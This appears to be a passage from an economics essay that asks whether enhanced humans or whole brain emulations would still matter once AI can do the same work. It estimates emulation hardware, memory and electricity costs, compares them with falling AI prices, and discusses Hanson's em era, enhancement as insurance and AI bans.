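Supporters of strong enhancement are less interested in raising average intelligence than in producing people with unprecedented abilities. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. The economic argument is that some discoveries may be beyond ordinary researchers, however many there are. If so, a few people with exceptional abilities could do more for growth than slightly enhancing millions, and mass adoption would be unnecessary.

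A thousand such people, each earning ten times the average in a workforce of 160 million, would raise total pay by less than 0.01%. Their economic importance would come almost entirely from their discoveries, provided that AI had not already made them.

Enhanced mathematicians might start contributing sooner than other enhanced workers. Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT, 2026) points out in *New cause area* that the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions by about age 20. Starting that early is plausible in mathematics, but someone who needs a laboratory and a team would probably take longer.

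The Olympiad results give this argument some support, because they show no sign that ability stops mattering among the world's best young mathematicians. But they can't show what would happen beyond the range of people who have lived. In the model, a brilliant researcher is equivalent to many ordinary ones, and progress still slows as ideas get harder to find. But the argument for unprecedented ability also requires that there be some valuable problems ordinary researchers would never solve, and examples from history can't settle how many of those there are.

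### Who would have access?

Because the price of polygenic testing could increase inequality, an essay from The Hastings Center argues that everyone should have a right to basic reproductive selection, and that European countries could provide it through their public health systems. Willy and Faria describe subsidies as one way to widen access, though some governments may prefer to restrict enhancement in the name of equality.

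Who receives the enhancement would affect the economy as well as fairness, because unequal access could produce many more exceptional people from the same number of treatments. In the worked example, the enhanced tenth came evenly from the whole population. If they came instead from families whose children would have averaged 110, a gain of 15 points would put about 0.9% of the population above 145, compared with 0.35% under even access. If the children would have averaged 90, the figure would be only 0.15%.

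Grosse and Zhou describe Swedish data in which earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers. A programme for families at the lower end might therefore raise wages from ordinary work by a larger percentage than one for families at the upper end, even if it produced few scientists. Whether unequal access helps or hurts total output depends on how much growth comes from the highest scorers.

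People's opportunities to use their talent also matter. If the Olympiad entrants from poor countries had published as much as those from rich ones, their output would have been about 50% higher. Governments and universities could pursue some of that gain now, with people who are already adults.

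## Would either route still matter economically once AI can do the same work?

Once AI can do a job, the price of using AI limits what an emulation or an enhanced person can earn for doing it. An enhanced person could accept lower pay and keep working, but an emulation could keep running only if somebody paid for its computers, which at today's prices cost far more than any ordinary salary.

### What one emulation would cost to run

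The most detailed estimate comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo. The numbers are rough, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, including the one that works out the number of chips. The argument has five steps:

1. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. For an emulation that can learn, computers have to store each synapse's connections, strength and recent history, which takes 3 to 5 petabytes in total.
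2. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The central estimate is 20,000 such chips per emulation, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000.
3. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour.
4. It runs at one to five times human speed, so each hour of its work costs between $8,000 and $40,000.
5. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much for the same work.

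The second step is optimistic. Dividing 3 to 5 petabytes by 80 gigabytes gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The 20,000 figure depends on storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work after those changes. Without the deletions, the estimate is about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour.

Arithmetic is less of a problem than memory. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so the software can update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. About 5,000 chips could then do the calculations, compared with at least 400,000 if the software updated every synapse 10,000 times a second. Speed is limited because all the chips have to finish one time step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds per step, but the calculations alone take about 11.

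Chips have also become more expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for mid-October. Renting 20,000 chips would cost about $55,000 an hour at the transaction price, or $71,000 at the advertised rate. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even six-year-old chips cost more to rent than they did in January.

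Forecasters expect a somewhat lower price. On the Metaculus question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 people estimated that one subjective hour of emulation would cost $5,306, with a range from $90 to $236,000. That is still about 27 times the cost of the skilled worker. The estimate doesn't confirm the memo's chip count, because these forecasters were not pricing today's hardware. Metaculus' median date for the first emulation was 2073, when chips should be much cheaper. But whoever wants to be first will probably run an emulation as soon as they can afford one, long before it is good value.

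### How far hardware prices would have to fall

By the formula used earlier, the number of emulations doubles every ln 2 × K / y years, where K is the price of one emulation's hardware and y is its yearly earnings. The research group Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. At a round $25,000, the hardware for one emulation costs $500 million. An emulation that worked around the clock at human speed for $200 an hour would earn $1.75 million a year:

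doubling time = 0.69 × $500 million / $1.75 million ≈ 200 years

At five times human speed, an emulation would take 40 years to earn back the price of its hardware. This figure and the one for the slower emulation both assume that the chips cost nothing to run and last forever. Investors usually expect an AI chip to last about six years, according to Asianet Newsable. In that time even the faster emulation would earn back only about a tenth of the price of its hardware, so nobody would build a second one to make money.

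Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the price of an emulation's hardware fell at the same rate and its earnings stayed at $1.75 million, copying would speed up as follows:

| Doubling time | Hardware price per emulation | Fall from $500 million | Time needed at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $25 million | 20-fold | 7.5 years |
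| 1 year | $2.5 million | 200-fold | 13 years |
| 1 month | $210,000 | 2,400-fold | 19.5 years |

These times are probably too short, because the 49% figure measures how fast chips calculate, but emulations depend more on memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take up 68% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026.

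EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, a fast type of memory made for AI chips. At those prices, 3 to 5 petabytes would cost between $72 million and $220 million. Even if the processors were free, the number of emulations working at human speed would take at least 28 years to double.

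Electricity is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites use nearly a gigawatt. At that rate, 20,000 chips would use about 13 megawatts, which costs roughly $1,000 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An emulation that earned $200 an hour would therefore lose money even if the chips were free. Chips would have to become about five times as energy-efficient for it to break even.

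### Why AI would get cheaper sooner

AI prices are falling much faster than chip prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after an AI first reached the score, and was still falling 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an average fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

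Even at the slowest of these rates, a given level of AI performance becomes 22 times cheaper in two years, while chips take nearly eight years to improve that much. AI developers benefit from better training methods and smaller models as well as cheaper chips, but the owner of an emulation benefits only from the chips, unless engineers find a way to run the same brain with less computing.

AI also starts out much cheaper. By the memo's calculation, a leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, a cost ratio of about a million to one. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. The memo acknowledges that these comparisons are not all like for like, since the emulation might write a better document.

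Test scores also leave out part of the cost of real work. Readers of Roodman and Bye pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results, and that AI companies may be selling at a loss. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reported a trial of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two most capable, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

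Some work therefore remains that AI can't take over, but living people already do it for a small fraction of what an emulation would cost. Emulations would first have to become cheaper than people, which would take more than a decade at the current rate of progress in chips. By then AI would probably have learned to do more of this work, and more cheaply than either people or emulations.

### Could a compressed emulation compete?

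Instead of running the full emulation, engineers might be able to train a smaller neural network to behave like it, a technique AI developers call distillation. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, cited in the memo, estimates that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's mental work. That is hundreds of times fewer than the detailed simulation needs. If engineers could cut the hardware 200-fold, an emulation would need 100 chips and cost $200 an hour at the memo's rental price, the same as the skilled worker.

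To train the smaller network, engineers would run the full emulation, record what it did, and adjust the network until it did the same. If they could record every simulated neuron in one region at a time, each second would supply a huge amount of data, far more than the emulation's outward behaviour alone. The author thinks a person's responses over the next few seconds would be fairly easy to copy, but doubts that the method would capture how someone's beliefs and memories change over months or years.

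To capture those changes, engineers might have to run the full emulation for just as long. A year of its experience would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed, which would take about ten weeks. That one-off cost might be affordable if shared among many copies. Running the emulation would also mean putting a person through a year of life to produce training data, which the author considers a serious moral concern.

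A cheap brain emulation would still have to compete with AI. It would keep the brain's machinery for functions that are useless in an office, and learning methods that evolved within the limits of living cells. Engineers could make a cheaper worker by removing or redesigning these parts, but at some point they would be building AI. On this argument, even compressed emulations are unlikely ever to compete. The argument depends on the brain being far from the cheapest way to do mental work. Falling AI prices support that, but only for tasks that AI can already do. Compressed emulations might still find work at whatever people continued to do better than AI.

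### Paying for a particular person

Some customers might want a specific person rather than just the work. A company might buy an emulation of its late founder for the founder's judgement. It could ask a living founder directly, and scanning would kill the founder anyway. At $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, running the emulation for a 2,000-hour working year would cost $16 million to $80 million. Some chief executives earn that much, so a few sales are conceivable.

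But these customers would need a more accurate copy than anyone else would. According to the memo, slight errors in an emulation's learning rules might produce "someone who is effectively drunk or insane". A cheap AI trained on the founder's letters and recorded meetings might also satisfy many companies, even though it would lack the founder's unrecorded memories.

The most willing buyers may be people who want to go on living. They could pay from their savings, so their emulations would not need to earn anything. If a million people each spent $100,000 a year, the total would be $100 billion, or about 0.1% of world output. That would be a real industry but too small to change the growth rate. For $100,000 to cover a full year at human speed, running an emulation would have to cost about $11 an hour, or 1/3,500 of the memo's figure. At the current rate of progress in chips, that reduction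 would take about 20 years.

### How long would an em era last?

Hanson has replied to another objection, that emulations would build human-level AI within hours of arriving and so make themselves obsolete. He measures the remaining work on AI in doublings of the economy. At past rates, he thought human-level AI was about three centuries away, or twenty doublings of 15 years each. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. If the economy then doubled every month, the emulation era would last ten months. But Hanson expects emulations to run so fast that each would experience at least a century per doubling, or at least a thousand years over the whole era.

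Hanson's critics imagined a million excellent researchers, each running a million times faster than a person, who would finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He gave several reasons to doubt this:

- Each researcher would cost at least a million times as much as one at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them all.
- Fast researchers could speed up most other fields too, so AI would not get far ahead of the rest of the economy.
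- Where economists have measured it, progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many would make it only ten times as fast.

Hanson concluded that emulations would speed up AI by less than a factor of two relative to other fields, which would leave at least five doublings.

This is a good answer to the claim that the era would last only hours, but it assumes emulations arrive while AI is still far from human level. If AI can already do their work, the era has no doublings left. The memo's speed limit would also make the era feel much shorter to the emulations, because at five times human speed, they would experience only about four years during ten monthly doublings. For their number to double every month at a skilled worker's pay, their hardware would have to become about 2,400 times cheaper. An em era can therefore happen only if AI stalls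 below human level for decades or governments hold it there.

### Enhanced people alongside AI

Enhanced people cost no more to feed and house than anyone else, and they don't need chips that could run AI instead. Cheap AI could reduce the value of their ability but not make them too expensive to employ. But nobody can copy them. A country that wanted a thousand more exceptional mathematicians would need a thousand births and about twenty years, while an AI company that trained one model that was good at mathematics could run as many copies as it had chips for. AI already proves major theorems, and mathematics is one of the fields where enhanced people could have started contributing at the youngest age.

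Cheap AI would change the financial return parents get from embryo screening. On Grosse and Zhou's figures, a gain of four IQ points is worth about $42,000 to $52,000 in lifetime earnings. If AI removed nine-tenths of the extra pay that goes with ability, the gain would be worth $4,200 to $5,200. A couple already having IVF would still recover the $3,250 that Genomic Prediction charged for screening, but a couple who started IVF for this purpose would not recover the $15,000 for a cycle. Under the same assumption, if a tenth of each generation gained 15 points, the eventual rise in labour productivity would shrink from 1.5% to 0.15%.

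#### Work that stays human

Economists expect a great deal of human work to remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a very good chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Assuming it happens, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5% annual growth, with 55% of American adults working or looking for work, compared with 62.6% in 2025.

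If those workers kept the usual premium for ability, the 1.5% gain in the example would still add about 1.3% to output, after allowing for the smaller workforce. But the forecast covers only how many people will work, not what employers will pay them for. Customers may want a living carer or performer, and the law may require a human judge. Intelligence would probably matter a good deal for a judge but much less in many of the other jobs. Emulations would gain less from these preferences and rules, because they have no bodies and governments would first have to recognise them as people.

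Checking AI's work could be a more valuable job. Suppose every piece of AI work needed a person's approval and nothing else limited output. If a tenth of the checkers each got through 15% more work, total output would rise by 1.5%. In an economy that AI had made ten times as large, that would equal 15% of output before the expansion. The benefit would disappear if people let AI systems check one another, or if the work became too difficult for an extra 15 IQ points to help anyone judge it.

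The case for using emulations to supervise AI is weaker. The memo argues that living people with AI tools could do it more cheaply, and that researchers can inspect an AI model's internal workings more easily than an emulation's. It is also hard to predict how trustworthy a person would remain after being emulated.

#### Enhancement as insurance

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* bases its safety argument for strong enhancement on the view that making powerful AI safe is an extremely hard intellectual problem, which money alone won't solve. People more able than anyone so far might solve it or find another way to avoid the danger. Suppose they would succeed in 50 years, and faster research on enhancement cut that to 40. The faster research would help if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived between those dates. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it would arrive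 in that decade is about 5%. At 10% a year, the probability falls to about 1%, because dangerous AI would probably have arrived before year 40.

Little of this value would appear in wages, because preventing a disaster benefits everyone and nobody can charge them all for it. The argument also assumes that solving the problem depends on high intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks wisdom and persistence would be harder to increase, and hopes some of the enhanced people would happen to have them.

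### If governments stopped AI

A ban on AI would help emulations compete only if it kept AI from doing skilled work. If governments allowed human-level AI and banned only more powerful systems, AI could help researchers build an emulation within a few years, but it would already be doing the emulation's job more cheaply. If they stopped AI well below human level, emulations wouldn't have to compete with cheap AI, but neuroscientists would lose the AI help that might let them develop emulation quickly.

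Under a strict ban, the economic importance of both routes would depend on how long governments could enforce it. In the no-AI timeline given earlier, the first enhanced workers start work in 2061 and affordable emulations arrive in 2075. If a ban began now and had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 49% chance of lasting until 2061 and a 37% chance of lasting until 2075. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, those figures fall to 17% and 8%.

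A lasting ban would preserve most of the value of enhancement. Employers would still pay for ability, and the larger gains from research would again depend on the number of very able people. Enhanced people could also help keep the ban in place. The *FAQ* suggests that if they offered a believable way to get the benefits people hope for from AI, companies would find it harder to justify building AI. Benson-Tilsen doubts this effect would be very large.

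Emulations could gain far more from a long ban, but only if hardware became much cheaper. AI companies currently pay for most of the progress in the chips that emulations would use. A ban might flood the market with second-hand chips, but 20,000 of them would still use about $1,000 of electricity an hour, and chipmakers would have much less reason to design better ones. If annual improvement in price-performance slowed from 49% to 10%, hardware would take about 55 years instead of 13 to become 200 times cheaper, which is the drop that allows emulations to double every year.
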